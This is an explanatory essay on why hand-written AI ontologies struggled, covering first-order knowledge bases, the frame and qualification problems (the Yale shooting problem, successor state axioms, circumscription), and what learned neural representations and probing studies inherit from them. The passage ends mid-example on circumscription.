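# Why hand-written world ontologies failed, and what learned representations inherit from that failure

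## What an ontology is and why a reasoning program needs one

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a system uses to describe the world. An ontology for hospital software might contain the kinds patient, drug and ward, the property of being contagious, and the relation of interaction between two drugs. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what kinds of things exist. *Ontology (Definition)*, an account by the computer scientist Tom Gruber, dates its adoption by AI researchers to the 1980s. A widely cited paper from the early 1990s gave it a technical definition, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization".

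From the 1960s, researchers in what became known as symbolic AI tried to write such categories by hand in a formal language. They added facts and rules, and expected a program to draw sensible conclusions from them. The approach produced some useful programs and the well-known Cyc project, whose staff spent decades writing down common sense. It did not produce general intelligence. The systems that replaced it learn their categories from data, and those categories may or may not match the ones people use. This matters because anyone checking what a learned system is doing has to put the question in human terms.

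### Categories and the facts stated in them

*What Are Ontologies, and Why Do We Need Them?* (Chandrasekaran, Josephson and Benjamins, 1999) uses electronics to distinguish an ontology from the facts stated in it. The ontology of electronic devices includes transistors, operational amplifiers and voltages, and the relation of being a component of something. "Circuit 35 has transistor 22 as a component" is a fact stated in that vocabulary, but the vocabulary alone doesn't determine whether the sentence is true. Two manufacturers could share every term and have no circuit in common, which is why Chandrasekaran and his colleagues hoped that companies would build product catalogs on shared ontologies.

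Chandrasekaran and his co-authors admit that the line is less sharp than the example suggests. The statement that operational amplifiers contain transistors belongs to the ontology, but it is also a fact about electronics. *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (Neches, Fikes and colleagues, 1991) describes layers instead, with very general notions such as time and causality at the top, models of a particular application below them, and assertions about the current state of affairs at the bottom. A rough test is to ask what changes when the situation changes. If a technician removes transistor 22 from the circuit, somebody has to correct the assertion about it, but the word "transistor" stays the same.

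An ontology can cause errors even when every stated fact is true. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a database of people whose designers had classified students and employees as types of human, alongside males and females. But students graduate, and some of them have jobs. Being a student is a role that a person plays for a while, so a program that treats "student" as a permanent kind will reason badly from correct records.

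Other choices are harder to call mistakes. In an example from Neches and colleagues, one knowledge base divides objects into physical and abstract ones, while another divides them into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things. Either scheme might suit its purpose, but combining them is difficult until somebody works out how their terms relate.

### A mug in a microwave

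Most hand-built systems stated their knowledge in first-order logic or something close to it. First-order logic has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and a few connecting symbols. Take a household rule about microwave ovens:

∀x (Dish(x) ∧ Metal(x) → ¬MicrowaveSafe(x))

In English: for every x, if x is a dish and x is metal, then x is not safe to microwave. (∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not".) A knowledge base is a store of such rules and facts, written in a formal language for a program to reason with. Suppose this one also contains two facts about a particular pan:

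Dish(pan3)

Metal(pan3)

The program's inference engine derives conclusions from the stored facts and rules. Here it substitutes pan3 for x, which turns the general rule into one about this pan. It then finds both conditions among the stored facts and adds the conclusion ¬MicrowaveSafe(pan3). The engine works only on the form of the sentences, so the derivation would be the same if "Metal" were replaced with "Q17" everywhere. Because nothing in the engine is specific to kitchens, the same one can serve medicine or manufacturing, and Neches and colleagues expected system builders to get most of their reasoning modules off the shelf.

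Now somebody puts a porcelain mug with a thin gold rim into the oven. The knowledge base contains Dish(mug7) and Porcelain(mug7). The rim may well spark, but the engine derives nothing about the danger because the knowledge base lacks the statement Metal(mug7). The rule is fine as far as it goes, and the logic is sound. It isn't obvious that anyone should add the missing statement, because by any ordinary standard the mug is porcelain.

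A knowledge engineer, the person who writes facts and rules into a knowledge base, can patch this with a new predicate:

∀x (Dish(x) ∧ HasMetalTrim(x) → ¬MicrowaveSafe(x))

The patch helps only after someone has looked at the mug and entered HasMetalTrim(mug7). The engineer could add a rule that derives metal trim from a gold rim, but then someone has to enter the gold rim and decide whether gold-colored paint counts. However long the chain of definitions grows, it starts from a description that no rule in the knowledge base supplied. A person types in that description, or a device such as a camera with its own recognition software produces it. In this sense, classification comes before inference, because a rule can apply to a situation only after someone or something has described it in the rule's vocabulary.

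When the description is missing, the logic produces no error. A cautious program would report that it cannot determine whether the mug is safe, but a program that assumes every dish is safe unless it can prove otherwise will heat the mug.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition, even in principle. They were rejecting a defense of traditional AI, which held that classification is a separate job and that a perception module will some day supply the reasoner with finished descriptions. The mug gives their argument some support. To a person laying the table it is a white mug, and the metal in its rim is worth mentioning only when someone wants to use a microwave. Chandrasekaran and colleagues make a milder version of the point about fruit, where an ontology for choosing pesticides and one for helping chefs would include different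 aspects of the same apples. Whether or not the strong claim about cognition is right, a useful description depends on the task, and a module without information about the task can't reliably select the right description.

### Expressing a problem and searching for its answer

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had set out the logical approach more than two decades earlier, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They held that the first step in designing a reasoning program was to decide what structure the world "is to be regarded as having". They split intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world in which the solution to a problem follows from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses this information to solve the problem and decide what to do. McCarthy's later paper *Epistemological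 Problems of Artificial Intelligence* describes the heuristic part more concretely, as searching spaces of possibilities and matching patterns.

To isolate the epistemological part, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", named after the motto "Show me". A human experimenter supplies the steps of a proof, and the program only checks them and acts if the proof is valid. If the program cannot reach the right action when a human finds every step, the representation is at fault and better search will not help.

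The mug fails this test because the knowledge base has no statement about the rim and no predicate for metal trim, so the experimenter has no proof to show. A heuristic failure can happen even when the knowledge base contains everything necessary. Suppose a house has 1,000 objects in it and one rule relates three objects at a time. There are 1,000³, or a billion, ways to substitute objects into that rule, and an engine that tries them blindly may not reach the useful one in time. Faster hardware or cleverer search can fix this problem, but neither can supply a missing predicate.

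McCarthy and Hayes also set a stricter standard, which they called epistemological adequacy. A representation meets it if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A description of a gas as a vast number of moving particles could be true and is valuable in theory, but nobody measures the position of each molecule. People measure the gas's pressure and temperature instead. The particle picture is inadequate for everyday purposes because no one can use it to state that John is at home.

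Ordinary language does far better, though they noted that it cannot express what people know about how to recognize a particular face. They mention this only in passing, but it matters a great deal. People can spot a gold rim at a glance but would struggle to write down how they do it. So the people who write a vocabulary can include the word "metal" without being able to write down the skill of applying it.

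McCarthy and Hayes wrote that defining even a naive, common-sense view of the world precisely enough for a program to act on it was "a very difficult task in itself". Their formalism immediately ran into the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. They saw one way around these difficulties, which was to simulate natural selection and let intelligent programs evolve. They thought this might work, but it looked dangerous to them because people might not understand how the resulting program worked, and it "might get out of control".

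### Categories that nobody wrote

Today's neural networks share the feature that worried McCarthy and Hayes, though they did not come from simulated evolution. A network turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a series of layers that do arithmetic on them. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that control this arithmetic, until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The vectors produced between input and output are the network's learned representation. It contains no formula such as Metal(x). If the network can tell metal from porcelain, the vectors for metal things lie in different places from the vectors for porcelain things.

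Sometimes the pattern is simple. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) begins with the well-known finding that subtracting the vector for the word "queen" from the one for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". In this case, gender is approximately a direction in the space of vectors. The hypothesis is that networks represent features in general as directions. The survey lists many supporting cases, but also exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

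Researchers often look for a category inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from the network's internal states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the simplest type, the linear probe. The researcher runs the network on many labeled inputs, records the vectors at some layer, and fits a classifier to predict the labels from those vectors. For each label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and picks the label with the highest sum. If it does well on new inputs, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form.

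The board game Othello has become the standard demonstration. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network to produce legal moves using only sequences of earlier moves, with no access to the board. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, could recover the state of each square from the network's activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) summarizes the non-linear result as an error rate of 1.7%, against 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

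Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to how the Othello squares were labelled. Linear probes that sorted squares into black, white and empty never got above 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the squares as mine, yours and empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes reached 99.6% in the best layer. The two sets of labels carry the same information if you know whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe can't make that switch because it only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations. The network had learned a category that nobody had given it and that the first researchers had not thought to look for.

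So a probe that fails may only show that the researcher asked about the wrong category. A probe that succeeds can also mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes in its review of the method that a probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which labels. The network also may not use the information that a probe can read. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the network's vectors at a square that belonged to the opponent, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the vectors alone, so in Othello, at least, it uses the category to choose moves.

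Othello is an easy case, though, because the board has a definite state and "mine" and "yours" are ordinary words once someone thinks to use them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that some machine concepts have no human word. They point to chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Some evidence for the general premise comes from *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compared the kinds of properties that people and 21 language models associate with abstract concepts. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, while the estimated ceiling for agreement among people was about 0.97. This measures what models write, and their internal states could be closer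 to ours or further away. Finding what in those states corresponds to a human concept is a research problem called ontology identification.

A model trained on enough photographs can learn to pick out a mug's gold rim without anyone defining metal trim, so nobody has to write down the skill that McCarthy and Hayes thought ordinary language could not express. But any user of the old system could read, dispute and correct the sentence Metal(mug7), and the trained model contains no such sentence. Which difficulties went away when categories were learned in training instead of written by people, and which moved elsewhere?

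## The frame problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

The rule about metal dishes describes a kitchen at a single moment. A program that plans also has to work out what the kitchen will be like after it acts, so it needs facts about change. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes proposed a notation for such facts, the situation calculus. In the same paper, they noticed that using it meant writing down many facts that no person would bother to mention.

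In "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969), McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because none of their premises implied that the caller still has a telephone after consulting the phone book. They added that premise, admitted that it was ad hoc, and named the general difficulty the frame problem.

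### Moving and painting blocks

In the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so a program has only some facts about it. A fluent is a property whose truth can change from one situation to the next, such as whether it is raining in a given place. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when somebody performs action a in situation s.

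McCarthy (1983), in *The Blocks World in Situation Calculus*, worked through the standard example, a set of colored blocks that someone can move and paint. Lightly adapted, his axioms for the effects of the two actions are:

Clear(x, s) ∧ Clear(y, s) ∧ x ≠ y → On(x, y, Result(Move(x, y), s))

Color(x, c, Result(Paint(x, c), s))

In English: if blocks x and y have nothing on top of them, then after you move x onto y, x is on y. And after you paint x with color c, x has color c. (McCarthy's own version lacks the condition x ≠ y, so it allows a block to end up on top of itself.)

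Suppose that in situation S0 a red block A and a block B stand side by side with nothing on them. A robot moves A onto B, producing situation S1. The program can derive On(A, B, S1) but not that A is still red, because the stored fact Color(A, Red, S0) is only about S0, and the only axiom that yields a color in a later situation is about painting. In first-order logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every case in which the premises hold, and these premises all hold in a world where blocks turn blue when a robot picks them up.

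To rule out that world, somebody has to add frame axioms, which list what each action leaves alone (↔ stands for "if and only if"):

Color(z, c, Result(Move(x, y), s)) ↔ Color(z, c, s)

z ≠ x → (On(z, w, Result(Move(x, y), s)) ↔ On(z, w, s))

On(z, w, Result(Paint(x, d), s)) ↔ On(z, w, s)

z ≠ x → (Color(z, c, Result(Paint(x, d), s)) ↔ Color(z, c, s))

Moving a block changes no colors and leaves every other block where it was. Painting a block moves nothing and changes no other block's color. Substituting A for z and Red for c in the top axiom now gives Color(A, Red, S1).

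Two actions and two fluents needed four frame axioms. In general, m actions and n fluents need about m × n, so a modest household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would need about 100,000. Adding a fluent for the temperature of objects would require another 100, nearly all stating that an action leaves temperature unchanged. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), McCarthy judged writing so many axioms infeasible for a general store of common sense. He also thought it had to be unnecessary, since people who describe an action to each other don't list everything it leaves unchanged.

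Frame axioms can also be false. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, considers the axiom that block C stays clear when someone lifts B off A. The axiom fails if lifting B causes another block to land on C.

### Assuming that things stay the same

What one would like to write is a single rule to the effect that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Raymond Reiter proposed such a rule in 1980, the frame default. In the notation used here it is:

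Holds(f, s) : M Holds(f, Result(a, s)) / Holds(f, Result(a, s))

The M means "it is consistent to assume". If f holds before the action, and nothing the program can conclude contradicts f afterwards, the program may conclude that f still holds. Block A was red in S0 and nothing contradicts its being red in S1, so the program may conclude that it is still red. If the robot had painted A blue, the effect axiom would make A blue in S1, and because a block has only one color, the default would not apply.

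Ordinary logic doesn't allow a rule of this kind, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Reiter's default logic is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can force a program to withdraw a conclusion. Whether an assumption is consistent depends on what else the program has assumed, so different choices can lead to different stable sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions. The stock example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Given the defaults that Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in another. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in all extensions, so it draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism.

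Reiter did not try his rule on any particular domain. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that in 1980 one could only call it promising. A few years later McCarthy proposed a related idea, minimizing change. He introduced a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and an axiom that facts persist through an action unless they are abnormal with respect to it. A technique called circumscription then restricts attention to the cases where as little as possible is abnormal. McCarthy expected this to keep the colors and positions of untouched blocks fixed, but it didn't. The failure became famous through a counterexample that does not involve blocks.

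### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote down four axioms about a person, usually known as Fred, and a gun:

Holds(Alive, S0)

Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))

Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s))

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Fred is alive at the start, and loading the gun makes it loaded. Living people tend to stay alive, but shooting Fred with a loaded gun is an exception and kills him. Everything stays as it was unless there is an exception. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and then shoots.

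Logicians call a complete story that makes all the axioms true a model of them (the word has nothing to do with trained models here). Hanks and McDermott found two models in which the set of abnormalities cannot shrink any further:

| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
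| S2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred dead, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| What is abnormal | Alive, during the shooting | Loaded, during the wait |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended model because no axiom covers what firing does to a gun.)

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is absurd, but the model contains only one abnormality, the same number as the intended one. Removing that abnormality doesn't help, because if the gun stays loaded, the axiom about shooting makes Fred's survival abnormal instead. Since neither set of exceptions contains the other, minimizing abnormalities does not rule out either model, and a program that accepts only what is true in both cannot conclude that Fred is dead.

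People choose easily because nothing happened during the wait that could have unloaded the gun, whereas a shot from a loaded gun explains a death. Minimizing change treats the unexplained exception and the explained one alike. Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they recast the example in default logic, and concluded that the nonmonotonic logics of the day were inherently unable to represent this sort of reasoning. Lifschitz points out that their default-logic version kept McCarthy's abnormality predicate and never used Reiter's frame default, so they had not shown that the frame default fails. In the late 1980s, however, most researchers seriously doubted that the frame default worked.

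### One axiom for each fluent

Reiter's next solution, from 1991, did without defaults. It built on work by Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert. Suppose an engineer has listed every action that can make a given fluent true and every action that can make it false. Then if the fluent changes, one of the listed actions must have occurred. If Bob was outside the room and is now inside, and entering is the only way to get in, Bob entered. Researchers call such statements explanation closure axioms. Reiter combined them with the effect axioms into a single successor state axiom for each fluent F:

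Poss(a, s) → [F(x, Result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))]

Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, and ∨ means "or". The formula γ⁺ states all the conditions under which a makes F true of x, and γ⁻ states all those under which a makes it false. So after any possible action, F is true exactly when either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

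For the blocks, with the condition Poss(a, s) left out for readability, the two axioms are (∃ stands for "there is"):

Color(x, c, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Color(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

On(x, y, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Move(x, y) ∨ (On(x, y, s) ∧ ¬∃z (a = Move(x, z) ∧ z ≠ y))

In the red block example, the action is Move(A, B), and the question is whether A is red in S1. Moving a block is not painting it, so the action did not make A red, and the part before the "or" is false. A was red in S0 and the action did not paint it another color, so the part after the "or" is true. Therefore A is red in S1. The derivation needs one extra fact, that Move and Paint name different actions, and otherwise uses only ordinary logic.

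If loading is the only listed action that affects whether a gun is loaded, the axiom is Loaded(Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ Loaded(s). The gun was loaded before the wait, so it is still loaded afterward, and the shot kills Fred as expected.

The number of axioms drops from m × n to roughly m + n, with one for each fluent and one for each action, defining when the action is possible. The household robot would need 1,100 instead of 100,000, though an axiom gets long when many actions affect its fluent. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* reaches a similar result by applying circumscription separately to the descriptions of what actions do and to the account of which actions took place. Waiting (a sneeze, in his version) then has no effects because nobody listed any, so a program cannot conclude that Fred survives by assuming that waiting had one.

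All of this depends on the lists being complete. If a child can empty the gun but the axioms omit this, a program using them will still derive that the gun is loaded, without marking the conclusion as uncertain. Brachman and Levesque (2005) mention this among the limits of the basic situation calculus, which does not represent hidden actions by outsiders, simultaneous actions, or continuous actions such as pushing an object across a table.

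Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one. The axioms now take little effort to write, but to compute the state of the whole house after one action, a program still has to derive, fluent by fluent, that almost nothing has changed. Thielscher's alternative describes how an action updates the state as a whole.

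### How the frame default came back

Meanwhile, the discredited frame default turned out to work. Lifschitz dates its low point to 1987, when nobody had yet used it to describe a specific domain and apparently no software existed for experimenting with it. That same year, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog was already a partial implementation of default logic. Prolog predated Reiter's paper, but nobody had thought to use it this way.

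The connection lies in how Prolog handles "not". When a Prolog rule contains the condition "not p", the system tries to prove p, and treats the condition as satisfied if the attempt fails. That is very close to "it is consistent to assume that p is false". Lifschitz's example has Alice in a room and Bob outside, and then Bob enters. The frame default becomes an ordinary line of Prolog:

in1(X) :- in0(X), \+ out1(X).

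In English, the rule is that X is in the room afterwards if X was in it before and the system cannot show that X is out of it afterwards. When asked who is in the room at the end, Prolog returns Bob and Alice.

Moving to this format required a seemingly minor change, turning "Anyone who enters will be in the room" from an implication into a one-way rule of inference. A program can also use an implication backwards: if shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, and Fred is alive after the shot, then the gun was not loaded. This backward step allows the unwanted model in a version of the shooting story that uses the frame default, because a program can assume that Fred survives and infer that the gun must have become unloaded earlier. A one-way rule doesn't allow that step, so the program derives that the gun is still loaded after the wait and then that Fred is dead, and there is no second extension.

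Prolog has limits, and on some simple programs it runs forever or crashes. Later systems called answer set solvers overcame many of these limits by borrowing methods from fast programs for logical satisfiability problems. Lifschitz credits these tools with turning the frame default into a basis for important applications. Reiter's original rule was sound enough, but people needed a better way to write the other axioms and software to try it on.

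### What people still had to supply

Shanahan considers the frame problem more or less solved, with work left to do on simultaneous actions, uncertain effects and continuous change. Gryz cites this view but is doubtful, and quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that every proposed solution had failed in at least one respect. Shanahan's view seems closer to the truth, because if somebody supplies the fluents and a complete list of what each action does to them, several methods can derive what stays the same without a long list of frame axioms.

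The frame problem takes its name from one of McCarthy and Hayes's early ideas for solving it, which was to attach fluents to a "frame", by analogy with the coordinate frames of geometry. McCarthy later compared choosing fluents to a choice in thermodynamics, where a physicist may take pressure and volume as the basic variables and calculate the others from them.

His example is the location of a block, which you can define as the object the block rests on or as the point on the table below it. Suppose a robot slides a block across the table with three others stacked on top. Under the first definition no location changes, because the bottom block still rests on the table and each of the others still rests on the same block. Under the second, all four locations change, and the engineer has to describe the movement of the upper three as an indirect effect. Researchers call the task of stating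 such effects concisely the ramification problem, which *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes as the dual of the frame problem. So how much an action leaves unchanged depends partly on the ontology, and neither the frame default nor the successor state axioms help anyone choose a good one.

McCarthy observes in *Concepts of Logical AI* that in most AI formalisms a person decides which phenomena to take into account before constructing the theory. A machine with human-level ability would have to judge for itself what is relevant.

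### Dennett's robots and Fodor's refrigerator

Philosophers took up this larger problem and kept the name. Daniel Dennett introduced it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but had not inferred that the bomb would come along.

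The designers build a successor, R1D1, that works out the consequences of its plans before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls. So the designers build R2D1, which sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, setting aside thousands of implications it has found irrelevant.

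R1's mistake is fairly technical, and an axiom about objects on moving wagons would fix it. The later robots have a harder problem. R1D1 could have all the right axioms, including a compact treatment of everything that stays the same, and still spend its time reasoning about the walls. R2D1 shows why a relevance filter doesn't help if it has to examine each fact to discard it. A person seems to disregard the walls without considering them at all.

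Jerry Fodor argued that the difficulty is more fundamental than speed, because almost any belief might turn out to be relevant to almost any other. No fixed, local portion of a system's knowledge is therefore guaranteed to contain what matters. Properties of the whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity, can matter as well. A program that consults only a small part of its knowledge may miss something important, and one that consults everything will be too slow.

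In an argument about ontology, Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any physical particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. When he switches the refrigerator on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so an action that changes almost nothing changes a property of every particle. The assumption that most facts survive most actions holds only if "fridgeon" is not among the fluents, so anyone who relies on this assumption must already have excluded such properties. Reiter's method can formally handle fridgeons, since the successor state axiom is easy to write and would be correct. But the formalism gives no reason to leave them out, and people who write ontologies do so without thinking about it.

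Patrick Hayes objected to how philosophers used the term "frame problem", and wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In his view, he and McCarthy had named a specific difficulty in describing actions in logic, and philosophers had applied the name to the general question of how a mind finds what is relevant. Gryz notes that Dennett admitted to stretching the term. Hayes has a point, because a critic who cites Dennett's robots as proof that nobody can state persistence in logic is wrong. But the relevance problem remains whatever it is called, since every successful treatment of persistence began with a short list of fluents that a person had judged to be relevant.

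### Tests on language models

A language model has no frame problem in the original sense, because nobody writes frame axioms for it. It still has to track what changes and pick out what matters, and researchers have started to test both.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether models can tell which facts are relevant to a task. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts about the surroundings, including a broken-down car, free ice cream at a mall, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, and propose a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed, and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, which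 makes the train delays relevant. The test is zero-shot, so the prompt contains no worked examples.

Oka ran 12 models five times each, including one in two versions, and scored the answers out of 60 on six criteria. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small open models did much worse. Phi-3 averaged 28.0, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters averaged 27.8, and Phi-1 scored zero every time.

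Oka takes the high scores as a sign that some models may be acquiring the capacities these problems call for, but the test is too weak to settle that. It consists of one task, and the only grader was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test. The prompt includes no map, so there is no correct route, and the grader could judge only whether an answer sounded sensible. Above all, the prompt explicitly asks the model to sort ten facts, a number R2D1 could have handled. Dennett's problem was how a system could find the few relevant facts among everything it has stored, without a person narrowing them down first.

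In a more recent test, closer to McCarthy's blocks, Wu and Liu (*ProRAC*, 2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 about sequences of actions in simple worlds of crates, trucks and blocks. Some questions came from *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a benchmark on tracking fluents and indirect effects, with sequences of up to 19 actions. Wu and Liu compared ordinary prompting with a method that calls the model once for each action and has it write out the state of every object each time. In a domain called Mystery, the second method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about effects from 45.5% to 91.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2% to 100%. The question sets are small (about two dozen items in this case, judging by the percentages), and Wu and Liu had to correct some wrong answers in the benchmark.

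Among the remaining errors, they found that models sometimes changed the state of objects the action didn't affect, and sometimes failed to update objects it did affect. They connect these errors to the frame problem. The connection is looser than they suggest, since the original difficulty was that logic had no concise way to state persistence, while a language model can state it easily but occasionally fails to apply it. Their method has a closer parallel in Thielscher's inferential problem, because it makes the model copy every unchanged fact forward at every step. In a domain with especially long state descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy on one type of question fell from 80% to 53%.

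These models are now old, and newer ones may well make fewer such errors. Research has also moved on to agents that act over many steps. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) examines whether an agent's plans fail because its record of the world has already deteriorated. But Wu and Liu's prompts, like Reiter's axioms, included a hand-written description of each action's preconditions and effects, so their tests measure how well a model keeps track of fluents that someone else has chosen.

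## The qualification problem: conditions nobody thought to list

Reiter's solution to the frame problem includes one axiom for each action, which defines when the action is possible. For example, an axiom might be that a robot can move a block if nothing is on top of it and the destination is clear. This axiom is false if somebody has glued the block to the table, or if the robot's gripper has jammed or its battery has run down. The engineer can add these conditions, but then someone will think of another.

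The qualification problem is the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, trace it to a 1977 paper by McCarthy about using a boat to cross a river. McCarthy wrote that the rule for a diesel boat would need a condition that no passing hawk has dropped a cow turd onto the exhaust stack, and another to exclude "some other event that no-one has previously thought of".

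### A puzzle about a boat

McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), develops the example through a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. A program can represent each state compactly as three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and then search for a path from 331 to 000. One solution takes eleven crossings and begins 331, 220, 321, as a missionary and a cannibal row over and the missionary rows back.

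McCarthy asked what justifies replacing the English puzzle with these three numbers. He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you exclude bridges, the person proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce, but nothing he suggests contradicts the text.

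In logic, the rule about the boat might start out as:

Rowboat(b) → CanCross(b, s)

After a few objections, it looks more like this:

Rowboat(b) ∧ HasOars(b, s) ∧ ¬Leaks(b, s) ∧ ¬∃m (SeaMonster(m) ∧ Near(m, b, s)) → CanCross(b, s)

Each condition may need a term that the knowledge base lacks. Even HasOars is too crude, because the boat also needs rowlocks, and the oars and rowlocks have to be unbroken and fit each other. The frame problem was milder in this respect, because the number of frame axioms depended only on the actions and fluents already in the knowledge base. The ways a boat can fail have no such limit, and an engineer has to think of each one before a program can reason about it.

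A long list of conditions also makes the rule nearly useless. An ordinary rule applies only when the program can prove all its conditions, so the program couldn't conclude that anyone can board the boat until it had proved that there was no sea monster nearby. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) makes the same point with another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check the tailpipe before they start the car, and even if they did, somebody could put a potato in while they walked to the front door of the car.

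McCarthy argued against having a program handle sea monsters by giving them a low probability. People settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before such things occur to them, he said, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This seems right. One can reserve a little probability for "anything else", but that is close to McCarthy's own solution, which was to let the program reason about an unspecified "something" that prevents the use of the boat.

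### Conclusions that a program can withdraw

People assume a boat works unless they have reason to think it doesn't. Like the frame default, this assumption requires nonmonotonic reasoning, because a new fact can overturn it.

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, gives the example of hiring someone to build a bird cage. If they leave off the top, you can refuse to pay, even if you never said that your bird could fly. But if you wanted the cage for a penguin and they put a top on it, you can't complain about the expense, because you should have mentioned the penguin.

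His formal method, circumscription, assumes that a predicate is true of as few things as possible. Let T(P) stand for the stored facts about a predicate P. Circumscribing P adds the following formula for any predicate Φ that one cares to substitute:

T(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In English, if Φ fits everything the facts say about P, and everything that is Φ is also P, then everything that is P is also Φ. In other words, no predicate narrower than P fits the facts. Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and let Φ mean "is A, B or C". This Φ fits the facts, and everything that is Φ is a block, so it follows that A, B and C are the only blocks. If somebody adds that D is a block, this Φ doesn't fit the facts, and the conclusion no longer follows.

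To deal with qualifications, McCarthy circumscribed Ab, the same "abnormal" predicate that he used for the frame problem. Everything is abnormal in some way, so he applied it to particular aspects of things. A version for the car, with Ab marking whatever would prevent an action, might be:

Poss(Start, s) ↔ Fuel(s) ∧ ¬Ab(Start, s)

InPipe(s) → Ab(Start, s)

Fuel(S0)

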